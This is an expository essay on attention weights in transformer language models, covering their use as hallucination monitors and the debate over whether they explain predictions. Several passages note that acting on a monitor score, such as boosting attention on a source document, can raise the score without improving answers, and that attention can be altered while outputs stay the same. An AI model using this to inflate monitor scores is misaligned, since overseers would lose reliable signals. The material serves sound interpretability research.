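# Attention statistics as monitors of a language model's internal state, and how far they can be trusted

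## What attention weights are and what a monitor must do

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, computes as it processes text. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much one piece of text contributes to the processing of another. Software can record the weights as the model runs, and researchers have built many scores from them to warn when a model is guessing, ignoring its source document, or describing an object that is not in the picture. Whether to rely on such a score depends on what the weights are, how people evaluate the score, and which of several different claims they make for it.

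### From text to attention weights

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "talked" may become "talk" and "ed" (MIT course notes, *Transformers*). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. The model uses the last token's vector from the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

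The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A head multiplies every token's vector by three of these matrices and so gets three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To process token *i*, the head compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token up to and including *i*. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

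$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function takes exponentials, which makes every term positive, and divides by their sum, which makes the weights add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the vectors' entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries would otherwise give more extreme scores. Tokens after *i* get no weight, because the model must predict them.

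The head then adds up the value vectors, each scaled by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, and values determine what information it carries. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that these two operations are separable, and that each head adds its result to the vector that the token carries through the layers.

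### One row by hand

In this example, a single head with $d_k = 4$ processes the text "Lisbon is warm", where each word is one token. The query of "warm" is (1, 1, 1, 1). Dividing its dot product with each key by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives the scores below.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) |
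| is | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 3) |
| warm | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and each weight is one exponential divided by that sum. The output of the head for "warm" is 0.665 × (0.1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 3) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (0.16, 0.82). "Lisbon" has the largest weight but adds only 0.07 to the first entry. Most of the output comes from "is", whose value vector is thirty times as long as that of "Lisbon".

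The weights are also shares of a fixed total. If the score of "warm" rose from 0 to 2, the weight on "Lisbon" would drop from 0.67 to 0.42, although nothing about "Lisbon" had changed. A low weight on a source document may therefore mean only that another token received a larger share. An attention sink, for example, is a token, often the first, that regularly receives a large share whatever its meaning.

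The three weights form one row of the head's attention map, the table of all its attention weights for one text. The first row of an attention map is always a single 1, since the first token can attend only to itself. An attention statistic is any number computed from attention maps. One example is a grounding score, which measures how much an answer draws on what the user supplied. If "Lisbon is" were the source and "warm" the answer, the sum of the first two weights, 0.91, would be a crude grounding score. Another example is the entropy of the row, $-\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$, which measures how widely the weight spreads. It is 0.83 here, and would be 1.10 if all three tokens had equal weight.

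Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers of 32 heads, computes 1,152 attention maps for every text. Storing the maps of one 32-head layer takes about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens, according to *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026), and the memory needed grows with the square of the text's length. Fast software therefore computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full map. A monitor has to collect its statistics during that computation or recompute the weights afterwards.

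Some layers have no attention map. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that fold all earlier text into a running state from which the model can no longer retrieve individual tokens. Many recent models mix such layers with ordinary softmax attention. In Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion parameters, only 12 of 48 layers use softmax attention (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026), so an attention-based monitor would have no attention map to read in the other 36.

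### What a monitor takes in and returns

A monitor reads a model's internal signals while the model answers, or afterwards, and flags likely failures. To check an answer against a document, the monitor runs the document, the question and the finished answer through a model, computes attention statistics at the answer's tokens, and combines them into one score. It raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. A monitor can score the whole answer or a much smaller part of it. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), which deals with models that describe images, scores single words that name objects.

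The attention maps can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. The internals of many commercial models are not accessible, so Volodichev and colleagues run the text through a smaller open model and take the statistics from that. This can make a good detector, but the maps show the smaller model's attention, so they are not direct evidence of how the original model arrived at its answer.

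Some scores are a single statistic, while others have to be fitted to data. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical fitting procedure. It takes the average and maximum attention entropy over an answer, along with a few similar numbers, and puts them on a common scale. It then fits a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of failure. The fit needs answers already labelled right or wrong, and a fair test needs other labelled answers that were not used in the fit.

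### What counts as a failure

The failure that most of these monitors target is hallucination: output that is false, or that the given text or image does not support. The definition joins two kinds of error. An answer can conflict with the supplied source, or it can conflict with the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls them faithfulness hallucination and factuality hallucination. (The word "faithful" has a different use for explanations, which comes up below.)

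An answer can be factually correct without being faithful to its source, and the reverse. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked what the document says is right about the world but wrong about its source. If the user wanted the truth, a model that repeats "Mars" is faithful to the document but factually wrong. *HalluLens* reserves the word "hallucination" for conflicts with the input or the training data, and treats factual error as a separate matter. Under this definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but does not hallucinate.

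*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition of hallucination determines the labels, and the labels determine what a test measures. A grounding score is clearly linked to errors against a source, but much more weakly to errors about the world. When the source is false, an answer that follows it closely is also false, and when the user supplies no source, the score has nothing to measure. A good result on one kind of error is therefore poor evidence about the other.

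### How researchers grade a score

When answers are labelled, researchers mostly report two numbers, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random failure is ranked above a random success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision (the share of alarms that are real failures) and recall (the share of failures that raise an alarm) over all thresholds. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of failures in the data, as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows, so an AUPRC reported without the failure rate is close to meaningless.

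AUROC and AUPRC can give different scores to the same ranking. Suppose a monitor ranks ten answers from most to least suspicious, and the two failures come second and fourth. The failure in second place outranks seven of the eight successes and the one in fourth place outranks six, so the failure ranks higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one failure and one success. AUROC is therefore 13/16, or 0.81. A common estimate of AUPRC averages the precision at each failure. One of the top two answers is a failure, as are two of the top four, so precision is 0.50 at both points and the estimate is 0.50, compared with a guessing level of 0.20.

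If each success is replaced by ten with about the same score, failures become rarer but AUROC stays at 0.81. Ten successes now rank above the first failure and twenty above the second, so precision is 1/11 at both points, meaning ten of every eleven alarms would be false, and AUPRC falls to 0.09. The two measures can differ widely even when AUROC looks excellent. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, gives a simulated case with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

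It does not follow that AUPRC is the better measure whenever failures are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that common belief, and their formulas make the difference exact:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right] \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{success}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

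In both, *t* is the score of a randomly drawn failure, and FPR(*t*), the false positive rate, is the share of successes that score above it. AUROC gives equal weight to every mistake, meaning every success that scores above a failure. AUPRC divides FPR(*t*) by the share of all answers that score above *t*. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there lower AUPRC more. This suits a team that can check only the few most suspicious answers. It suits a hospital or a court less well if a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm, because the failures that matter most there are those with low scores.

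### Four claims about a score

Papers and products that use attention statistics tend to slide between four claims:

1. The weights show what drove an output.
2. A statistic of the weights predicts failure.
3. The statistic does so for the right reason, and keeps doing so in new settings.
4. It still does so once someone acts on it.

Using attention weights to tell what drove an output assumes that they are a faithful explanation, one that reflects what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. The two are easy to confuse with attention weights, which are simple to extract and display as coloured words. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, note the temptation to read the weights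 as the reasons for a prediction. Asking people whether the coloured words look sensible tests only plausibility. Evidence of faithfulness requires interventions, such as deleting the tokens with the largest weights to see whether the output changes, and those with the smallest to see whether it stays the same. Even this evidence is indirect. No one can directly observe a model's decision process, and the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Jacovi and Goldberg call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than treating it as a yes-or-no property.

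Showing that a score predicts failure takes different evidence: the score must be tested on labelled answers that weren't used to build it, reach an AUROC clearly above 0.5, and be compared with signals that are easier to compute, such as the probability the model gave its own answer. None of this requires faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Counting the highlighted punctuation marks would predict errors perfectly, but we would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answers. A faithful explanation can also fail to predict errors, since a model may use exactly the right sentence but misinterpret it.

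A high AUROC may also come from a confounder, a third factor that affects both the score and the failure rate. Answer length and word position are common candidates. Researchers can check for this by comparing the score with a blind baseline, a detector that uses only such surface features, and measuring how much of the score's advantage remains among answers of equal length. Benchmarks can also leak the label in other ways. On HaluBench's unfiltered answers, Volodichev and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 from a simple word-frequency classifier that saw only the answer, even though judging whether a document supports an answer requires reading the document. Only tests on other models, tasks and kinds of text, with the threshold unchanged, can show whether a monitor works in new settings.

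Acting on a score makes the model's outputs differ from those the score was tested on. A developer may alter the attention weights as the model runs, pick the best-scoring of many answers, or train the model to score well. Each of these can improve the score without improving the answers. For example, raising the weights on a source document raises a grounding score by construction. Bang and colleagues mention this general hazard, known as Goodhart's law, in connection with models tuned to a benchmark. Checking for it requires counting errors after the change, using labels that do not depend on the score, and measuring AUROC again on the new outputs.

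The evidence a monitor needs depends on its use. A team that uses attention statistics to flag outputs for human review doesn't need proof that attention explains the model, but it does need results from text like its own. A product that colours passages of a document to show users why the model gave its answer is claiming that those passages drove the output, and even a high AUROC doesn't support that claim.

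## Do attention weights show what drove a prediction?

By 2019, researchers commonly coloured words by their attention weights and treated the darkest ones as the reasons for the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation and concluded that it is mostly wrong. Other groups replied with tests of their own. Most of these tests need only a trained model, some text and a way to change the attention weights, so a developer can repeat them.

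The early tests used small classifiers. A typical one classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the text word by word in both directions and produces one vector, the hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a probability. Each text therefore has one row of weights to study. But a word's weight applies to its hidden state, which also contains information from the surrounding words.

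### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They trained models to classify film reviews (the IMDB dataset and the much shorter texts of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), tweets about drug side effects, news topics and hospital discharge notes. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

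They compared the weights with two standard measures. The gradient shows how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is how far the prediction moves when the word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

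With the LSTM encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on one class of newsgroup posts to 0.47 on one class of the diabetes notes. Between attention and leave-one-out, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Replacing the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately raised the agreement with gradients to between 0.48 and 0.84. Mixing information between words therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement.

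Jain and Wallace concede that most words in a long text hardly matter, and that the more or less random ranking of these words could lower τ. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two still agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the sentence-pair task. Jain and Wallace also warn that neither measure is the ground truth, and that nobody knows how high τ should be for attention to count as an explanation.

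### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times per text, and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one negative review, the model put much of its weight on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling changed the prediction little.

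They then searched for the weights that differed most from the model's own while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum, 0.69, when no word has weight in both. For scale, changing the weights of a two-word text from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives a JSD of 0.37. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to 0.69. In the review above, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and the output was still 0.01, so at least one of the two sets of weights points to the wrong word.

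Notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in these notes are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, and moving attention weight away from them changed the prediction a lot.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, worked out why shuffling often does so little. The final layer is linear and the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1, so its output before conversion to a probability (the logit) can be rewritten:

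$$W\sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i \left(W h_i + b\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state of word *i*, and $W$ and $b$ are the parameters of the final layer. The term in brackets on the right is the logit the model would produce if all the weight were on word *i*. The actual logit is the average of these terms, weighted by attention. Suppose three words have logits of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, which correspond to probabilities between 0.88 and 0.92. Then every possible set of weights gives a probability in that range, so shuffling the weights can change the probability by at most 0.04.

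This is roughly what the LSTM produces. On news articles from the AG News dataset, a single hidden state gave an average probability of 0.89, and on SST 0.71. The encoder had spread the evidence over nearly every position, including words that mean nothing for the task. When Tutek and Šnajder added a training term that kept each hidden state close to its own word, the SST average fell to 0.59, and shuffling then cost 18 points of F1 instead of 5. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here on a scale of 0 to 100.)

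Their results also show that the harm from shuffling depends on the task. Without the extra term, shuffling lowered the score by 4 points on AG News, 13 on IMDB and 22 on the anemia notes. The shuffling test can therefore give different results for the same kind of model, so anyone who relies on it has to run it on their own task.

### Removing the items with the largest weights

Shuffling changes all the weights at once. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a more modest claim, that large weights at least mark the hidden states that matter most to the layers above. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed to another class. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

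The first test compared the sentence with the largest attention weight to a randomly chosen one. In the main model, whose last attention layer weighs whole sentences, removing the top sentence usually had more effect than removing the random one. When it didn't, the two weights were mostly close. Both results are evidence that attention weights reflect a sentence's influence on the prediction. However, in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Removing the top sentence changed the decision when removing the random one did not in only 8% to 12% of texts. That is surprisingly few, given that these models usually choose among ten or fewer sentences. One explanation that wouldn't count against attention is that texts are redundant. In a question about sport, for example, several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

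A harder test is to remove items in order of weight, largest first, until the decision flips. A good ranking should need only a few removals. Serrano and Smith compared the attention ranking with a random order and with a ranking by gradient, meaning how strongly the decision responds to each attention weight. Attention often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient. In every model with an encoder, the number of texts where the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention ranking did.

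Often a very large number of items had to be removed before the prediction changed, and in some models it was nearly all the items in the typical text. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) reports averages for a similar test that deleted the words themselves, starting with those that had the most attention. The test had to delete 56% of the words with an LSTM encoder, 59% with BERT, an early transformer, under an added attention layer, and 41% with an encoder that treats each word separately. If a prediction survives the loss of half the text, a user can learn little about it from a heat map that highlights five words.

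Serrano and Smith found the same effect of the encoder. Decisions flipped much sooner in models whose encoder looked only at neighbouring words, and sooner still in models without an encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as the gradient or better. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance, which fits the evidence well. The weights contain some information about importance, but too little to justify a particular decision.

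### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made the main published objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations with other importance measures but criticized the search for alternative weights on several grounds.

A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. If a researcher replaces the weights by hand, the result is no longer a model that anyone trained, and there is no evidence that any trained model would attend that way. The search for replacement weights also treated each text separately, which made it far too easy. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output number. Finding another set of weights shows only that the original set is not the sole possible explanation, and the original can still be one of several.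 Finally, Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests to replace the search, and ran them on LSTM classifiers for six of the same two-class datasets.

**Uniform weights.** They trained a model that gives every hidden state the same weight. If it performs as well as the original, the task doesn't need attention and is a poor test of what attention explains. F1 (now on a scale of 0 to 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts, so they dropped both datasets. They kept SST, where F1 also fell only slightly, as a borderline case. F1 fell most on the diabetes notes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

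**Random seeds.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values and compared the attention weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that the search found very different weights for that class. This is a problem for monitoring, because two equally good models can have quite different attention statistics on the same text.

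**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** They took the attention weights from the trained LSTM and fixed them inside a small network that processes each word without its neighbours. Arbitrary weights should be useless there, but these helped on all four remaining datasets and beat the weights that the small network learned for itself.

**A trained adversary.** They trained a new model to make the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible, by minimising

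$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

TVD (total variation distance) measures how much the predictions $\hat{y}$ differ between the adversary *a* and the base model *b*; with two classes, it is the change in probability. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their attention weights $\alpha$ differ, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Unlike the search, this method produces one set of parameters that has to work for every text.

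The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | LSTM, adversary | Small network, uniform weights | Small network, LSTM's weights | Small network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
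| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversaries in the fourth column differ from the base model by an average JSD of at least 0.4, more than the two-word swap described earlier, and they lose almost no accuracy. So, as Wiegreffe and Pinter state, models can attend very differently and still predict almost the same. Their curves of prediction change against attention change mostly support the view that attention is easy to manipulate, though they also show that the text-by-text search made this look easier than it is. On SST, however, the adversary could move the weights by almost any amount without changing its predictions.

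The last column is their best evidence on the other side. Except on anemia, the adversary's weights are of little use to the small network. The adversaries in this column are more extreme than those in the fourth, and on diabetes the adversary's own F1 had dropped to 0.690, so that comparison isn't entirely fair. The IMDB comparison is clean because the adversary still scored 0.905 with its own weights, while the small network scored only 0.700 with them. An LSTM can predict the answer from almost any position because its hidden states mix information from different words. The small network depends on the weights being on words that matter, which is where ordinary training had put them.

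Tutek and Šnajder are less convinced by the adversary test. An adversary that copies the original model's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may make their attention more similar. And without knowing which words were relevant, one can't tell whether a high JSD means the adversary's attention is a false explanation or a second good one.

My reading of the exchange would be hard to fit into either title, and the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest.

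### Faithful to the model or convincing to people

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that alternative weights are no objection, and the proper test is to ask people whether they find it plausible. If it has to be faithful to how the model reached its output, Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense, because the weights alone don't reveal that process when very different weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this too, and advise caution to anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights.

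Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, show how to measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. Their model predicts from a sentence how one person or group feels about another. To measure faithfulness, they masked each word in turn to find the one whose loss lowered the model's confidence most, then recorded where that word ranked by attention. To measure plausibility, they showed coloured sentences to crowd workers and asked which colouring explained the sentiment better. On one of their tasks, ordinary attention did not focus on the words the model relied on, although the model performed reasonably well.

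### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. In most of the papers they discuss, the goal is to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed to find those words. Some multiply each word's input vector by its gradient. Integrated gradients refines this by averaging the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Other methods delete a word and measure how the prediction changes.

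Their main argument is that these methods cover the whole computation from input words to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after earlier steps have mixed information from different words. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes about one line of code and one backward pass through the model. They also find it odd that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients instead of using the gradients directly.

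The argument is sound for the stated goal, but saliency methods don't always beat attention in practice. In the word-deletion test by Chrysostomou and Aletras, a lower share of deleted words means a better ranking. With the LSTM encoder, integrated gradients averages 33% and leave-one-out about 42%, against 56% for attention, over their five datasets and two kinds of attention. With BERT, leave-one-out still does better than attention (44% against 59%), but integrated gradients is only slightly better (55%), and gradient times input is worse (73%). The test also favours leave-one-out, because that ranking itself comes from deleting words.

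Bastings and Filippova list other limits. Removing a word may leave a text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. This affects every removal test described above. Also, one number per word can't express how words work together, as in "not good".

### Words that count against the prediction

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supported the prediction or opposed it. Lopardo and colleagues made this precise in 2024 for a transformer with one attention layer and a linear final layer. With a single head, the output is

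$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t \left(W v_t\right)$$

where $v_t$ is the value vector of word *t* and $W$ belongs to the final layer. Suppose three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their terms $W v_t$ are −1, 4 and 0. Their contributions are −0.6, 1.2 and 0, and the total of 0.6 means "positive". The word with the largest weight pulled towards "negative".

They compared this with LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words, records the predictions and fits a simple linear model to them. For long texts, the importance that LIME gives to word *t* is approximately

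$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t W v_t - \alpha'_t W v'_t\right)$$

where the primed terms belong to the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. LIME therefore takes account of the final layer and can return a negative number, and the raw weight does neither. The gradient also has a part proportional to $\alpha_t$, which helps to explain why attention and gradients correlate at all. These formulas hold for one layer only, and Lopardo and colleagues say that errors could build up in deeper models.

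Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether an item supports or opposes a prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how often this matters by removing the word or image region with the largest weight. If that item supported the prediction, the model's confidence in it should have fallen. With raw attention, confidence rose instead in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on AG News and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%.

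Liu and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the sign of the gradient, but its size seems to matter at least as much in their results. The sign alone gave 16%, 18% and 27%, while the size alone gave 15%, 7% and 25%. They also found that violations became more common as they added layers, for almost every method they tried.

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the earlier formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect. They compute "efficient attention", which isolates the components of the attention matrix that affect the output, and report that it has a causal role in predictions on tasks that need context. If they are right, efficient attention can explain some outputs, but this doesn't show that the raw weights in an ordinary heat map can.

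### From small classifiers to large language models

The three studies from 2019 that began the debate tested classifiers with one or two attention layers, so their numbers don't carry over to a large language model. Attention weights could be a better or a worse guide to what drove a prediction in a large model. One reason to expect better is that language models, like translation models, depend heavily on attention, so their weights are more likely to affect the output. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which uniform weights made a translation model much worse, while random weights hardly affected text classification.

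However, any one set of attention weights seems to matter less to the prediction in deeper models. When Tutek and Šnajder went from one LSTM layer to three, the drop in F1 from shuffling the weights on IMDB shrank from 13.4 points to 1.4, though they call these experiments preliminary. A transformer with dozens of layers mixes information between tokens many times, so a weight in layer 30 applies to a vector that may contain little of the original word.

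The tests also need changes. Serrano and Smith point out that when a model chooses from a whole vocabulary, almost any removal might change the output, so a changed output is weak evidence that the removed text mattered. A developer could instead measure how much the probability of the model's answer falls after removing the most-attended passages, and compare that drop with the drops from removing the same number of passages chosen at random or by gradient ranking. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention (2026)* likewise treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need checking by ablation (disabling part of the model).

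### Why a poor explanation can still predict errors

A monitor doesn't need to explain a prediction faithfully, so several of the failures above don't affect it. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on which words have them, so the row from the "Lisbon is warm" example has the same entropy in any order. The shuffling test is therefore not evidence against entropy as a predictor. Similarly, a grounding score that adds up the weight on a source document stays the same if weight moves from one word of the document to another.

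Alternative weights are also less of a problem for a monitor than for an explanation, because a monitor uses only the weights that the trained model computes. In the frozen-weight test, those weights raised the small network's F1 on the diabetes notes from 0.404 to 0.753, which shows that they contain real information. A single weight may be a noisy sign of importance, but a statistic that combines thousands of them can still be useful if the noise partly averages out.

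The attention weights and the error may have a common cause. If a question concerns something the model has learned little about, the model's queries may match no key especially well, so the attention spreads out. That lack of knowledge also makes a wrong answer more likely. High attention entropy would then predict the error even if forcing the attention onto one token did not correct it.

But the common cause may also be a confounder such as text length. A row with *n* tokens has a maximum entropy of ln *n*, so longer texts allow higher entropy.

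## From attention weight to actual influence in transformers

Unlike the small classifiers of the 2019 tests, a large language model has a thousand or more attention heads, and many later layers transform the output of most heads. A token can also influence the answer even when the answer's tokens give it no attention weight. Suppose the first line of a document names the winner of an election, and a head in layer 5 copies the name into the vector of the word "she" further down. If a head in layer 20 attends to "she" while the model writes its answer, the name comes from the first line, but the attention map in layer 20 puts almost no weight on that line.

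Heads also differ a lot in what they attend to. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give an example from Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model. Asked for a kicker's shortest field goal, the model listed kicks of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave large weights to those three numbers in the source text, while two others, in layers 6 and 25, gave large weights to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful head's weights with those of the rest.

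### Weight times value vector

In the "Lisbon is warm" example, the word with the largest weight added little because its value vector was short. The same can happen with an attention sink. Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.8 and a content word a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2 respectively. The sink then adds a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the content word adds one of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A heat map of the weights would make the sink look four times as important, although the content word adds a vector five times as long.

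Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a measure. They replace the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length (norm) of what token *j* actually adds:

$$\left\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \right\rVert \qquad f(x) = \left(x W^V + b^V\right) W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ converts the result to the dimension of the vectors that the layers pass on. The measure for a whole layer is the length of the sum of the vectors from all heads, so vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out.

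They applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the marker it uses to separate paragraphs. These tokens contribute little when measured by norm. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the largest weights mostly fell on the shortest vectors. For ordinary words it was −0.06, so their weights aren't misleading in the same systematic way. Vector lengths in a head typically varied by about 22% around their average.

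Norms and weights could be checked independently in a translation model, because people had marked which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest norm gave an alignment error rate of 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for the largest weight. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 60.4% and 68.5%. Using norms instead of weights therefore reduced errors, but by much less than choosing the best layer did.

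The norm still covers only one step of the computation. It also doesn't measure the vector's direction, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers hardly use.

### Different weights, same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that in long texts, many different sets of attention weights give exactly the same output from a head, which they describe as the weights not being identifiable. Suppose three tokens have single-entry value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2, so the later layers receive the same value from the head in either case.

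For a text of *n* tokens and value vectors with $d_v$ entries, the attention weights can move in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without changing the output. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so they can always move at least slightly in any of these directions. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 1,000 tokens would leave at least 935 such directions.

This affects attention statistics as well as explanations. The first set of weights above has an entropy of 0.95 and the second has 1.05, so an entropy-based uncertainty score could change even when the head's output does not.

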